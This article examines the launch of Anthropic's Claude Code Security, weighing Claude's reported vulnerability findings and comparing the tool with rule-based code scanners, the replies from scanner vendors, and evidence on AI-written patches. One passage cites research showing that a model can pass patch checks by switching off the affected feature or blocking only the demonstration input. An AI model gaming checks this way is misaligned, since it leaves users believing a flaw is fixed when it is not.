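Claude models have since found flaws of this kind in open-source software. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities it reports to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). In early November, the dashboard listed roughly 95 CVE records. Five were for authentication bypass or broken authorisation, including a flaw in the chat platform Rocket.Chat that gave attackers administrator permissions. About seven in ten of the records were for memory errors.

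### Three bugs out of 500

Carlini and colleagues wrote that some of the vulnerabilities had gone undetected for decades. Two weeks later, in the launch announcement, Anthropic described the whole set as "bugs that had gone undetected for decades, despite years of expert review". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, kept the "some" in her report for *Fortune* on the same day. In Anthropic's later marketing, the product page *Claude Security* again includes a qualifier, while *Defense at the pace threats now demand* refers to hundreds of bugs that survived decades of human review. The researchers' wording is the safest because they published no list of the bugs' ages, so the number that are decades old is unknown.

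Many sceptics objected that Anthropic had described only three bugs out of more than 500. In Goodin's thread, one user asked for CVE numbers and links to the fixes, without which outsiders couldn't check anything. Another asked whether Claude had flagged 500, 5,000 or 5 million problems to find the 500 real ones.

A Hacker News user tracked down the three patches within a day. On 20 February, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that none of the three bugs seemed to have a CVE number and that the fixes for GhostScript and OpenSC had not yet appeared in a release. Carlini and colleagues called all three bugs patched, which was true of the projects' source code, but people who installed official releases of GhostScript and OpenSC were still running unpatched versions. The missing CVE numbers are weaker evidence against the bugs, because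 maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without publishing an advisory.

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, answered the mockery on Hacker News in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted on 8 February. He wrote that the researchers he talked to did not think it was a joke. He argued that finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software problem, because the work follows patterns, many examples are public, and models can use tools to check their progress at each step. He also asked why the leading labs would fake such results when they could afford to buy real ones.

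This is a good reason to think that the 500 bugs exist. It helps less in deciding what they mean for SAST, because rules are also best at work that follows patterns. Others with some experience took a similar view to Ptacek's. lebovic agreed that Anthropic's post was light on details and read like marketing, but had just watched Opus 4.6 find a real vulnerability in a public API after more than 100 uninterrupted steps. Earlier models would have needed a lot of prodding to do the same. The blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* treats the main finding as already known, since people in open-source security had been saying in October 2025 that language models could find vulnerabilities.

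Anthropic later published figures on false alarms for a much larger set of findings. By 2 November 2026, according to its dashboard, various Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in a year. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 6,009, a precision of 94.2%. This is hard to compare with Claude Code's 14% precision in Semgrep's experiment, because the models, the software and most of the bugs were different. The firms also counted a real bug as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it.

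Anthropic gives no separate figures for the 500 vulnerabilities from February. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. Anthropic has continued to work on open-source code in other ways, including a project in which Claude flagged 493 issues across 25 programs (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*).

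### Minutes, hours and weeks

Claude Code Security also gained a reputation for finding many vulnerabilities within hours, but no first-hand timing supports this. Anthropic gave no scan time at launch. Carlini and colleagues remarked on how quickly Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities, but the only figure they gave in hours was for earlier fuzzing, which had used millions of hours of processor time on some of the projects.

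Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the research, spoke to both Axios and *Fortune*, but neither reported how long a search took. Goldman compared the model to a junior security researcher, "only much faster". *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?*, by the analyst firm Futurum, also interpreted Anthropic as claiming an advantage over human researchers. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* does say "within hours", but it is describing how long a later model, Mythos Preview, takes to write attacks on known vulnerabilities. It is unclear where the claim about the February tool came from.

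Speed would not distinguish Claude Code Security from SAST, since conventional scanners also deliver their findings within hours, as Semgrep's three-hour limit on cross-file analysis suggests. People were impressed by how fast the tool was compared with a human expert.

The best-documented timing comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 6 March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in all of 2025. This result is easier to trust than the February total because Mozilla judged the severity itself.

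Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage, but some might have been in its training data. The researchers then moved to the current version of Firefox, where any flaw Claude found would be new, and started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three researchers confirmed it. By the time they submitted it to Mozilla, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

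Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each crash first. In total, they scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. If each vulnerability had its own report, about one report in five concerned a vulnerability. That is close to the precision of the coding agents in Semgrep's experiment, but the other reports were more useful here. Developers could reproduce the crashes, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in its next release, whether or not they affected security.

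The twenty-minute figure is a first-hand time for a single bug found in a research project. The two-week figure is harder to interpret because Ben Asher and colleagues did not state how many copies of Claude were running at once. The pace also depended heavily on people, since Claude found crashes faster than three researchers could check them. Anthropic still describes human review as the step that limits how many vulnerabilities it can report.

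Opus 4.6 was also much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. The researchers spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the Firefox bugs into working attacks, and two succeeded. Both worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that limits the damage such bugs can do. Mythos Preview later found many more bugs, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla shipped another 271 fixes in April as a result.

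Ben Asher and colleagues didn't run a static analyser on Firefox for comparison either. They found that Claude works best when it can check its work with a separate tool, which for a memory error can be a program that detects crashes. To check a patch, they tested whether the original bug still occurred, then ran the project's own tests to see whether anything else had broken. For a similar check of the invoice page, somebody would first have to specify which customers may see which invoices.

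## The launch on 20 February 2026 and the contrast with rule-based scanners

Claude Code Security launched as a feature of Claude Code on the web, the browser version of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic only outlined the workflow, and reporters covering the launch added some details of the interface.

### From repository to patch

A scan had six steps:

1. The user connects a GitHub repository and asks Claude to scan it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026).
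2. Claude reads the code, works out how its parts interact and how data moves between them, and notes possible vulnerabilities.
3. Claude re-examines each finding, tries to prove or disprove it, and drops those that look false.
4. It rates the severity of each remaining finding and its own confidence in it.
5. The finding appears in a dashboard with an explanation in plain language, and Claude suggests a patch.
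6. A developer reviews the patch and decides whether to apply it. The tool applies nothing without this approval.

Each finding came with a file path, a line number and a standard category such as command injection, in which an attacker gets the server to run commands. After writing a fix, Claude prepared a commit (a recorded change to the code) that the team could review and merge like any other (Sawers, 2026, *Anthropic brings ‘frontier cybersecurity’ to Claude Code as cyber stocks slide*).

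The severity rating measures how much harm a flaw could do if it is real, and the confidence rating reflects how sure Claude is that it is real. Anthropic added the confidence rating because source code alone often isn't enough to tell. A team could therefore see a finding with high severity but low confidence.

The third step matters most for the comparison with SAST, because false alarms were the main weakness of the coding agents that Semgrep tested in 2025. Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities* called it an "adversarial verification pass" that raises the share of valid findings. How much it helps depends on which findings it removes. Suppose Claude first reports 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real, and the check wrongly drops two of the real ones. If it also removes 90% of the false alarms, 18 real flaws and 8 false alarms remain, and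 precision rises from 20% to 69%. If it removes only a quarter of the false alarms, 60 remain, and precision rises only to 23%. Recall falls slightly in both cases, because the check drops two real flaws and cannot add any that Claude missed.

Claude may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own findings, because the same model does both. If it raised a false alarm because it never opened the file containing the permission check, it will probably make the same mistake when it looks at the same files again. Rechecking is useful only if Claude looks for new evidence. In Anthropic's February research, that evidence was often a crash, and OpenAI's Aardvark also tries to trigger the flaws it suspects. Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention running the customer's code. Logan Graham of Anthropic told Goldman that Opus 4.6 can use tools to test code, but he was describing the model, so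 it is unclear whether the product did this at launch.

The /security-review command from August 2025 already told Claude to recheck its findings and drop the doubtful ones, so self-checking was not entirely new. The analyst James Berthoty, cited in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, thought the new capabilities largely mirrored Claude Code's existing security features. He has a point about the underlying method, but the new product scanned whole repositories and gave security teams a place to manage the results.

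Anthropic limited access because the same abilities could help attackers. Customers on its Enterprise and Team plans could apply for the research preview, and open-source maintainers could apply for free, faster access. By the end of April, hundreds of organisations had tried it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

### Patterns, snippets and lines

Anthropic wrote that static analysis catches common problems, such as exposed passwords and outdated encryption, but often misses flaws in business logic and access control. It said Claude Code Security, by contrast, "reads and reasons about your code the way a human security researcher would".

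Anthropic's examples, exposed passwords and outdated encryption, make SAST look simpler than it is, because a scanner can often find these by matching a short piece of code. Anthropic did not mention SQL injection, which better scanners look for by tracing data through the program. It then listed "tracing how data moves through your application" among the new tool's strengths, although taint analysis does the same thing.

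Most reporters repeated the contrast, and some made it stronger. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Code Security* paraphrased Anthropic as saying that static analysis can only compare code with known vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had written "known vulnerability patterns". Software composition analysis compares software with a list of known vulnerabilities. A taint rule instead describes how SQL injection works in general, so it finds the flaw in the invented billing application's customer search even though nobody has ever listed that flaw as a vulnerability.

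SiliconANGLE wrote that a static analysis tool checks "each single snippet of code" against its rules. That fairly describes simple rules and Semgrep's free edition, but not CodeQL's global analysis or Semgrep's cross-file analysis. Penligent, a security vendor, did distinguish classic rules from these more advanced analysers.

Of these accounts, a blog post by VibecodedThis came closest to saying that scanners work line by line, describing the older method as checking whether a line matches something known to be bad. Even simple scanners usually work on a syntax tree rather than individual lines, and no single line of the customer search contains the whole flaw.

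VentureBeat first wrote that the scanner CodeQL matches code against known patterns, then that it analyses data flow within predefined queries and can tell whether tainted input reaches a dangerous function. The second description is accurate, and it makes the difference from Claude Code Security clearer. CodeQL can follow data a long way through a program, but someone has to specify what it looks for.

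The same article overstated two points. It said that no rule set covers the business logic and access-control flaws that Claude catches, but GitHub and Semgrep both publish rules for missing permission checks. Duarte and colleagues' results suggest that those rules are limited. The article also said that Claude read the commit history and inferred an incomplete fix in GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF. By Anthropic's account, Claude did this only in GhostScript.

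The contrast is therefore between rules and a model, both of which can be used to analyse code without running it. Expert Insights' *Claude Code's New Security Capabilities* (2026) put the new tool in the same general category as SAST, and Resilient Cyber placed it "in the static analysis paradigm". If Claude only reads the code, it also meets the definition of SAST.

### Working without a rule

The best-supported part of Anthropic's claim concerns the need for rules. A SAST scan checks code against rules that people wrote beforehand, whereas Claude can generate a hypothesis about a possible flaw after reading the code. Merritt Baer, the chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, described this to VentureBeat as a shift "from pattern-matching to hypothesis generation". For example, Claude found the GhostScript bug after reading an old fix.

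SiliconANGLE describes an application with one module in a niche programming language that a scanner's rules don't support. A conventional scanner can do little with that module until somebody writes a parser and rules for the language. A model can try to read the module without them, though it will probably make more mistakes in a language that was rare in its training data.

Claude can also use the many clues that programmers leave about what a program is supposed to do, in function and variable names, comments, tests and similar code elsewhere. For example, a test called `test_customer_cannot_open_other_invoice` makes it fairly clear that customers should not be able to open each other's invoices. A language model can treat that name as evidence, whereas a taint rule ignores it.

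It is less certain how well AI systems can infer an application's intended behavior. CSIS argued that they lack the contextual awareness to understand fully how a complex application should behave. That is probably right about applications whose owners never wrote their policies down. In many others, the code contains enough clues for an AI system to make a reasonable guess, which is more than a standard rule can do.

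### How much of the codebase does Claude read?

In one respect, a conventional scanner analyses the whole program while Claude analyses fragments, although some descriptions of Claude Code Security suggest the opposite. Goldman wrote that it can review entire codebases, more like a human expert would. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, used the word "holistically" and thought the tool could replace any static analyser or run alongside it.

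A conventional scanner applies each of its rules to every file it can parse, while an agent has to choose which files to open. VentureBeat reported in its coverage of the earlier /security-review command that Claude Code explores large codebases through tool calls, starting with the proposed change and moving outwards for context. A tool call might search for a function's name or open a single file. Claude Code Security, announced in February, scanned more than one change, but it was built on the same agent and so also had to choose which files to open.

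That limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Semgrep's largest test application had 250,000 lines, or about 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) at roughly ten tokens per line. Opus 4.6 could not hold that much, so the agent must work through such a program in parts. *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's help page for the successor product, advises customers with large repositories to scan particular folders instead of everything. Claude can still open files outside those folders when it needs context.

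A human expert also reads selectively, so the comparison with a person is more accurate than the phrase "entire codebases". Selective reading can work very well if the reader knows where trouble is likely, but it makes an empty report hard to interpret. Claude may have studied a file and found it safe, or never opened it. An empty report from a scanner means only that none of its rules matched the code it managed to analyse. The silent Semgrep failures showed that users can't always assume a scanner analysed everything.

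### The invoice page under the new tool

The invoice page shows what Claude would have to work out. The page checks that a user is logged in, then displays whichever invoice the web address names. Suppose the application also has a page for downloading invoices:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>/pdf")
@login_required
def download_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get(number)
    if invoice.customer_id != current_user.customer_id:
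        abort(403)
    return send_file(invoice.pdf_path)
```

This function compares the invoice's owner with the user and rejects the request if they differ. If Claude reads both functions, it can notice that only this one has the comparison. It can then infer that customers should see only their own invoices, and that whoever wrote the first page forgot the check. Nobody needs to write an ownership rule for this application, which is an advantage over the standard rule packs.

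Claude should then try to disprove the finding. The application might replace `Invoice.query` with a version that returns only the logged-in customer's records. In that case the first page is safe, and the comparison in the second is only an extra precaution. The replacement could be in a file that neither page mentions, and Claude could miss it. Claude Code often failed in this way in Semgrep's 2025 test.

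Some defences are not in the repository. The firm may have set up its database to hide other customers' rows, or it may let only its own accountants reach the application. Claude cannot find these facts by reading more code. Globes' *Claude Code reshuffles the cybersecurity deck* similarly noted in February that the tool lacks information about how an organisation is structured and what it considers sensitive. Anthropic now warns in its help page for Claude Security that a threat model written from the code can miss how a company has deployed the software and which patterns it has accepted.

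Claude could also miss the flaw. It might open only the first page, see the login check and stop there. A comment such as "access checked upstream", even one years out of date, could lead it to drop a correct finding during verification. Without the download page, Claude would have much less evidence that customers are not allowed to share invoices, because the column name `customer_id` shows whose invoice it is but not who may read it.

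If Claude reports the flaw, the severity depends on what data is exposed. On the scale Anthropic now uses for Claude Security, a flaw that requires a login and lets an attacker read but not change data can rate as high if the impact is serious. It would be medium if it exposed only a small amount of harmless information. Claude's confidence should probably be moderate, because two similar functions are good but not conclusive evidence of the firm's policy.

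The obvious patch copies the two-line ownership check into the first page. This would stop customers from reading each other's invoices, but it might also lock out the firm's accountants, who use the same page and have no customer number. The patch puts Claude's guess about the policy into code, so the developer who approves it has to know who should be able to open an invoice, as well as whether the code works.

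### The figures missing at launch

Anthropic's launch announcement gave no precision or recall for Claude Code Security, no cost per scan and no comparison with a named scanner. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the false-positive rate before and after self-verification, which would have shown how much the third step reduces false positives, but its article gives no figure. On its later product pages for Claude Security, Anthropic says the tool reduces false positives but again gives no rate.

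The announcement also cited as evidence the 500 vulnerabilities from the February research and Anthropic's statement that Claude had been "extremely effective" at securing the company's own systems. Customers cannot tell from either how many false alarms to expect or how many flaws the tool will miss. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* reported that threat researchers were more cautious. They said that models tended to be best at finding lower-impact bugs and that many organisations still needed experienced people for the serious ones.

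Anthropic did not mention in the announcement that two scans of the same code could give different results. In a later help page, it calls the scans "stochastic by design" and says the agent adapts its analysis to each run, which allows the depth needed to find logic flaws. This may be true, but a customer who scans once still doesn't know what a second scan would have found. A single precision or recall figure would have been incomplete without some indication of how much it varied between runs.

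Cost is also hard to reduce to one number. Anthropic now charges for Claude Security by the token, and a first scan can take from several minutes to hours, depending on the size of the repositories. Even so, Anthropic could have published the cost of scanning a few well-known projects.

The terms of access made it hard for outsiders to compare the product with conventional scanners. According to CyberScoop, testers had to agree to scan only code that their company owned and had the right to scan, which ruled out third-party code and open-source projects. Maintainers could presumably scan their own projects, but a customer who followed these terms could not run the product on the open-source applications that researchers had used to test CodeQL and Semgrep.

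## What code-scanning vendors said it does and does not replace

Cybersecurity shares fell after the launch, and companies that sell code scanners soon published replies. These companies stood to lose business if customers gave up scanners for Claude, and each reply recommended the company's own product. None dismissed Claude Code Security, and most called it real progress and advised customers to use it alongside a conventional scanner. Semgrep's *Will there be more security engineers in the future, or fewer?* (2026), posted on 19 March, differed from the rest by disputing several of the other vendors' arguments.

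### Results that change from run to run

Several vendors thought language models were unsuitable for formal uses, such as compliance audits, because they can give different answers about the same code. In *Anthropic Made AppSec the Center of Cyber, and It Needs to Be*, Cycode's chief executive wrote that "The AI found it sometimes" would not be a defensible answer in a SOC 2 audit, a common audit of how service companies protect customer data. Veracode said that Claude Code Security wasn't designed to produce deterministic results for compliance, and that some regulated industries would be uncomfortable using probabilistic output as evidence.

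Semgrep replied that human security reviewers aren't deterministic either, and that security teams already use many tools that aren't. It accepted that the variation is a drawback but didn't expect it to prevent widespread adoption. The comparison with people is a good one, because two penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, rarely produce the same list of flaws, yet companies routinely show their reports to auditors.

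An auditor mostly wants to know whether a company looked for vulnerabilities and dealt with the ones it found. A tool whose results vary can provide evidence of this if the company keeps each report and records what it did about each finding. Cycode's objection is stronger when somebody later asks whether a scan in March should have caught a particular flaw. The company can check by rerunning a deterministic scanner on the March code, but a model might find the flaw on a second scan even though it missed it on the first.

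According to Snyk's *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Code Security*, Snyk's researchers use generative AI to discover new vulnerability patterns, turn them into rules and send those rules to every customer. This is a sensible use of a model, but it means that even a deterministic scanner can pass unchanged code one week and fail it the next, unless it uses the same rules both times.

Variation does more harm in a release gate, an automatic check that stops code from shipping. If Claude detects a flaw in 80% of its runs, the chance that at least one of three scans misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A developer whose release is blocked might rerun the scan in good faith, since the first report might well have looked like a false alarm. New false alarms can also block a release even when the code they flag hasn't changed. Semgrep's repeated runs in 2025 produced findings that only partly overlapped,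 which suggests that both problems would occur in practice.

A team could reduce the first problem by keeping every finding open until a person closes it, whatever later scans report, but that wouldn't help with flaws that no scan has found yet. So the vendors have a reasonable case for using rules in a gate, at least for flaws that rules can describe, but a weaker case about audits.

### The path behind a finding

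Snyk also argued that a deterministic finding comes with better evidence. If its scanner reports an SQL injection, it can show the path the data takes from source to sink. A model, by contrast, might misread the data flow and confidently report an injection in a safe query. In Semgrep's 2025 experiment, nearly all the SQL injections that Claude Code reported were false alarms.

Snyk went further and wrote that confidence in such findings is high because the analysis is mechanical, which doesn't follow. Snyk's scanner had 74% precision on Gnieciak and Szandala's small C# projects, the same as GPT-4.1. Finding a path doesn't prove that the checks along it fail, and many of CodeQL's false alarms came from checks it didn't recognise.

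The path is still useful because it makes a mistake easier to spot. A developer who sees the data pass through a function called `clean_name` knows which function to open. Claude can describe a path too, but the developer must first confirm that every step exists in the code.

A working attack is better evidence than either. Semgrep compared current models to an energetic junior penetration tester who does best when told to come back only with exploits that work. A taint path could not prove the flaw in the invoice page, but a tester could prove it simply by logging in as one customer and opening another's bill.

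### Finding flaws and fixing them

Snyk wrote that "finding vulnerabilities has never been the hard part." In its account, a better scanner only lengthens the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. A tool reports a flaw, the security team ranks it and opens a ticket, and a developer gets to the ticket three sprints (planning periods, often of two weeks) later. The developer then has to understand code that somebody else may have written, and might introduce another problem while fixing the first.

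Cycode had heard similar complaints from two unnamed customers. One was a financial company whose developers had started using GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Within a quarter, the AI-written code was producing more findings than people could review. The other, a large software company, said it needed a record of its overall security more than it needed a better scanner.

Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic. According to a copy of its dashboard on the security site Openwall (2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and knew of patches for 97 (about 6%). By November the share had risen to about 12%, but disclosures had more than tripled. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic said that finding bugs had become vastly more straightforward and that the bottleneck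 was people's capacity to review, report and patch them.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary company. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were receiving unsolicited reports from an outside company. Firms with paid engineers can sometimes fix flaws much faster. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster.

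Snyk's "never" is also too strong. Standard rules missed every access-control flaw in Duarte and colleagues' test, and nobody can schedule a fix for a flaw they don't know about. A second Snyk post, *Claude Code Security* (2026) by Manoj Nair, says instead that the bottleneck has shifted from finding vulnerabilities to validating AI-written fixes, which implies that finding them was once the harder part.

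Semgrep saw the history differently, writing that finding vulnerabilities had long been fairly cheap but too few people had the talent to do it, a limit that models are now removing. It also explained why defenders can't stop looking. Suppose a program has 10,000 unknown vulnerabilities, and a defender and an attacker each spend $1 million to find 100 of them. If every flaw is equally easy to find, their lists will share about one flaw. Even if the defender promptly fixed all 100, the attacker would still have about 99 to use.

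The queue makes precision important, since every false alarm takes time from the people who make the repairs, whether it comes from a conventional scanner or from Claude. It is also odd to cite the queue against a tool that drafts patches, and Anthropic now advertises Claude Security as a way to keep vulnerabilities from sitting in one. Snyk agreed that AI belongs in the repair process. Its own `/snyk-fix` command runs Snyk's scanners, has a coding assistant such as Claude Code write the fix, scans again and opens a pull request for a person to review. Anthropic's product and Snyk's both rely on a language model for the patch and differ mainly in what checks it afterwards.

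### Do AI-written patches add new flaws?

Snyk claimed that a patch from Claude has "a coin-flip chance of introducing a new vulnerability", because the patch is itself AI-generated code. It based this on insecurity rates of 62% from the BaxBench benchmark and 45% from Veracode. In the preceding paragraph, Snyk had said that language models are great at tasks like writing a fix for a well-understood finding.

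The 62% figure doesn't measure what Snyk's argument requires. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues) asked models to write the back end of a web application, its server-side code, from a description. Its 392 tasks combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. It tested whether each solution worked, then ran attacks that security experts had designed for that application.

BaxBench reports on its website that 62% of the best model's solutions are "either incorrect or contain a security vulnerability". This includes code that is secure but incorrect, such as a calculator that adds wrongly. Snyk defined the figure correctly when it introduced the benchmark, but later in the same post called it the insecurity rate. Snyk also reported that Claude Opus 4.5, the top performer, wrote secure and correct code 56% of the time. That model's total failure rate was therefore 44%, so the 62%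 figure was already out of date for the best model.

Snyk's second post also changed a BaxBench result. It said that about half of the working solutions had critical authorisation or business logic flaws, but the BaxBench figure covers every kind of vulnerability that the attacks tested for, including SQL injection and path traversal.

Newer results show progress and a remaining problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and on 40 new applications for which a language model wrote the tests and attacks. One member of the team also works at Snyk. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of working programs that an attack could exploit.

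| Tasks | Works | Works and is secure | Working programs with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New, easy | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New, medium | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| New, hard | 83% | 25% | 70% |

Part of the drop on the new tasks comes from stricter testing. The automatically written attacks that von Arx and colleagues used flagged more than twice as many solutions to the original tasks as the experts' attacks had. Snyk was therefore right that models still write a lot of insecure code when they start from scratch.

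Patching differs from writing new software because the model starts with a program that mostly works, already knows what is wrong, and changes only a small part of the code. The closest BaxBench setting is a prompt that warns the model about the specific vulnerabilities a task might lead to. BaxBench treats this prompt as unrealistically helpful for writing new software and uses it to estimate the best security a model could achieve.

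*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared AI-written fixes for real bug reports from popular Python projects with the developers' own fixes. The researchers scanned the files before and after each fix with CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner. If at least two scanners found something new in the same file, a researcher inspected it by hand.

In fixes for 2,294 bug reports, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano model introduced 3 confirmed vulnerabilities and the developers introduced 2. Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, introduced 135 vulnerabilities in its fixes for about 21,000 reports, compared with 12 from the developers. Llama's vulnerabilities affected only 131 reports, or 0.6%.

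The true rates are certainly higher, because the study could count only flaws that two scanners detected, and standard rules miss most access-control problems. But even if the study missed nine out of every ten affected fixes, the rate would be about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 nano and 6% for Llama, far below 50%. Most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs, so the rate for security patches could differ.

Some individual cases are still worrying. In one, users had asked a project to strengthen its password protection, which already used Argon2, a good method. Llama wrote a replacement based on SHA-256, which is much easier to attack by guessing passwords, and added a check using the even weaker MD5. The agent OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced 44 vulnerabilities, 35 of them while working on just three bug reports. For one of those reports, it changed more than 500,000 lines. Across the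 study, vulnerable fixes tended to touch more files, so a patch that changes far more than the flaw requires deserves extra suspicion.

A patch can also leave part of the original vulnerability in place, which seems to be much more common than adding a new one. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a patch and another looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. Every exploit the second agent finds becomes another test that the final patch must pass. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the second agent found a new exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one.

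Checking for the original bug and running the project's own tests, as Anthropic's researchers did for Firefox, is a sensible start, but judging by the 41%, it often isn't enough. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a model can pass such checks by switching off the affected feature or by rejecting only the exact input used in the demonstration. The paper says a fix is worse than none if it stops the demonstration from working and breaks part of a feature, because people then believe the problem is gone.

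Snyk's remedy was to scan every patch with a deterministic tool before merging it. This would work well for the customer search in the invented billing application, because the scanner reported a path before the fix and should report none afterwards. It would do little for the invoice page, where standard rules reported nothing before the fix and would also report nothing after a useless patch. Checkmarx's *AI Code Needs AI Security* promoted a feature that makes sure fixes don't break the build or other parts of the program, but a patch can pass that check too and still leave the flaw exploitable.

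Semgrep agreed that models couldn't yet write secure code but expected this to change, and said AI companies were already using Semgrep to tune their models' output. It didn't think better models would eliminate the backlog of vulnerabilities. If a model's code has half as many vulnerabilities per line as an average developer's, but companies produce ten times as much code, they end up with five times as many vulnerabilities.

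In August 2026, Snyk's Stephen Thoemmes published a benchmark of fixes that must be both secure and functional. According to its title, Snyk's repair tool raised the success rate of leading models by over 14%. This kind of test bears much more directly on Snyk's February argument than BaxBench does.

### Rules for thousands of repositories

The vendors' last argument was about running a security programme in a large company. Veracode said that established scanners, unlike Claude Code Security, ran on every change, blocked releases that broke company policy, sorted findings into standard categories and produced evidence for auditors. Checkmarx called Anthropic's tool "deep and novel" and its own broad and fast, with controls that work across thousands of developers. The scanner company Mend.io added in *Why Claude Code Security Is a Big Moment for Application Security* that AI can't force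 developers to run scans or apply fixes.

This was a fair description of a research preview. A company with 2,000 repositories needs to know which ones nobody has scanned, who owns each finding and which deadlines have passed, and a good explanation of one flaw doesn't provide that information. Cycode likewise said that somebody has to merge duplicate findings, decide whether the affected service faces customers and send the finding to the right team.

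But none of this depends on whether rules or a model found the flaw. A scanner can't force anyone to apply a fix either. Companies do that by requiring a scan in their release process, and they can require a model's scan in the same way. Anthropic had offered an automatic review of every pull request since August 2025, so even the preview's limits depended partly on which Anthropic tool a customer used. Veracode also listed human approval of each patch as a limitation, although Snyk's repair command ends with human review too.

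Cost may be a more lasting difference. Cycode warned that running a large model on every code change would be hard to budget for, but gave no figures. As a rough guide, the main Claude Code runs in Semgrep's 2025 experiment cost $114 for 11 applications, or about $10 to search one application for six types of flaw. At that price, a company could search 1,000 similar applications for about $10,000, which seems affordable a few times a year. Repeating the full search after every change would cost about $10,000 a day for a company that makes 1,000 changes a day. Prices and models have changed since, and reviewing only the changed code costs less, but a rule-based scan is still much cheaper to repeat.

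Cycode also argued that large customers prefer a neutral supplier. It pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had their own cloud security tools, yet the independent company Wiz still sold for $32 billion. The example shows that an independent vendor can prosper next to much larger ones, but it offers little evidence about which tool finds more flaws.

Semgrep wrote more bluntly that many customers buy code scanning only to meet a requirement. They can already use Semgrep's free edition or the scanning built into platforms such as GitHub, and now they can use a language model too. These buyers have little need for Claude's depth or an expensive scanner's management features. If Semgrep is right, conventional vendors could lose them even if no model is shown to find more vulnerabilities. Cycode was more optimistic, pointing out that free tools had existed for years without driving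 out paid platforms. Both could be right, because a bank with thousands of repositories has different needs than a small firm with one compliance form to fill in.

Semgrep also answered sceptics who pointed out that nothing had changed after OpenAI announced Aardvark in 2025. It expected change to be "slow and then all at once", as it had been with AI-written code. When it made this prediction, Semgrep had a new product to sell that combined rules with a model and, in its own benchmarks, found eight times as many real flaws as a model alone. But the prediction is still a reason to read the other replies with caution. Many of the gaps they listed in Claude Code Security were in a preview a few days or weeks old, and Anthropic could fill most of them without making the model any better at finding flaws.

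### What the vendors conceded

The vendors conceded a good deal about detection. Snyk wrote that deterministic analysis "won't discover novel zero-days", and that no traditional scanner could have understood the compression bug in CGIF as Claude had. It recommended AI for new kinds of discovery, complex logic bugs and analysis across files, and said AI is especially good at finding broken access control. Checkmarx agreed that rule-based scanners often miss subtle flaws that depend on context. Veracode credited Claude Code Security with finding vulnerabilities across files, and Cycode called it a genuine technical advance. By May 2026 Snyk had built Claude into its own platform.

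These concessions deserve some weight because companies seldom praise a rival without reason. But they do the vendors less harm than it might seem, since a customer who accepts that the two methods complement each other will keep paying for a scanner. In their replies, none of the vendors reported testing Claude Code Security. Snyk relied on Anthropic's account of the 500 vulnerabilities, and Checkmarx's description of how the tool reasons closely follows the launch announcement.

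The vendors' concession about novel bugs has the best support, since CGIF's maintainer fixed a flaw that standard rules would probably have missed. Their concession about logic flaws fits the known limits of standard rules, but a customer can't tell from it how many of Claude's reports will be false. Their concession about cross-file reasoning is the most doubtful, because the better scanners already follow data between files, and Claude Code did badly in Semgrep's 2025 test when a permission check was spread over several files.

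## What scanning source code leaves uncovered

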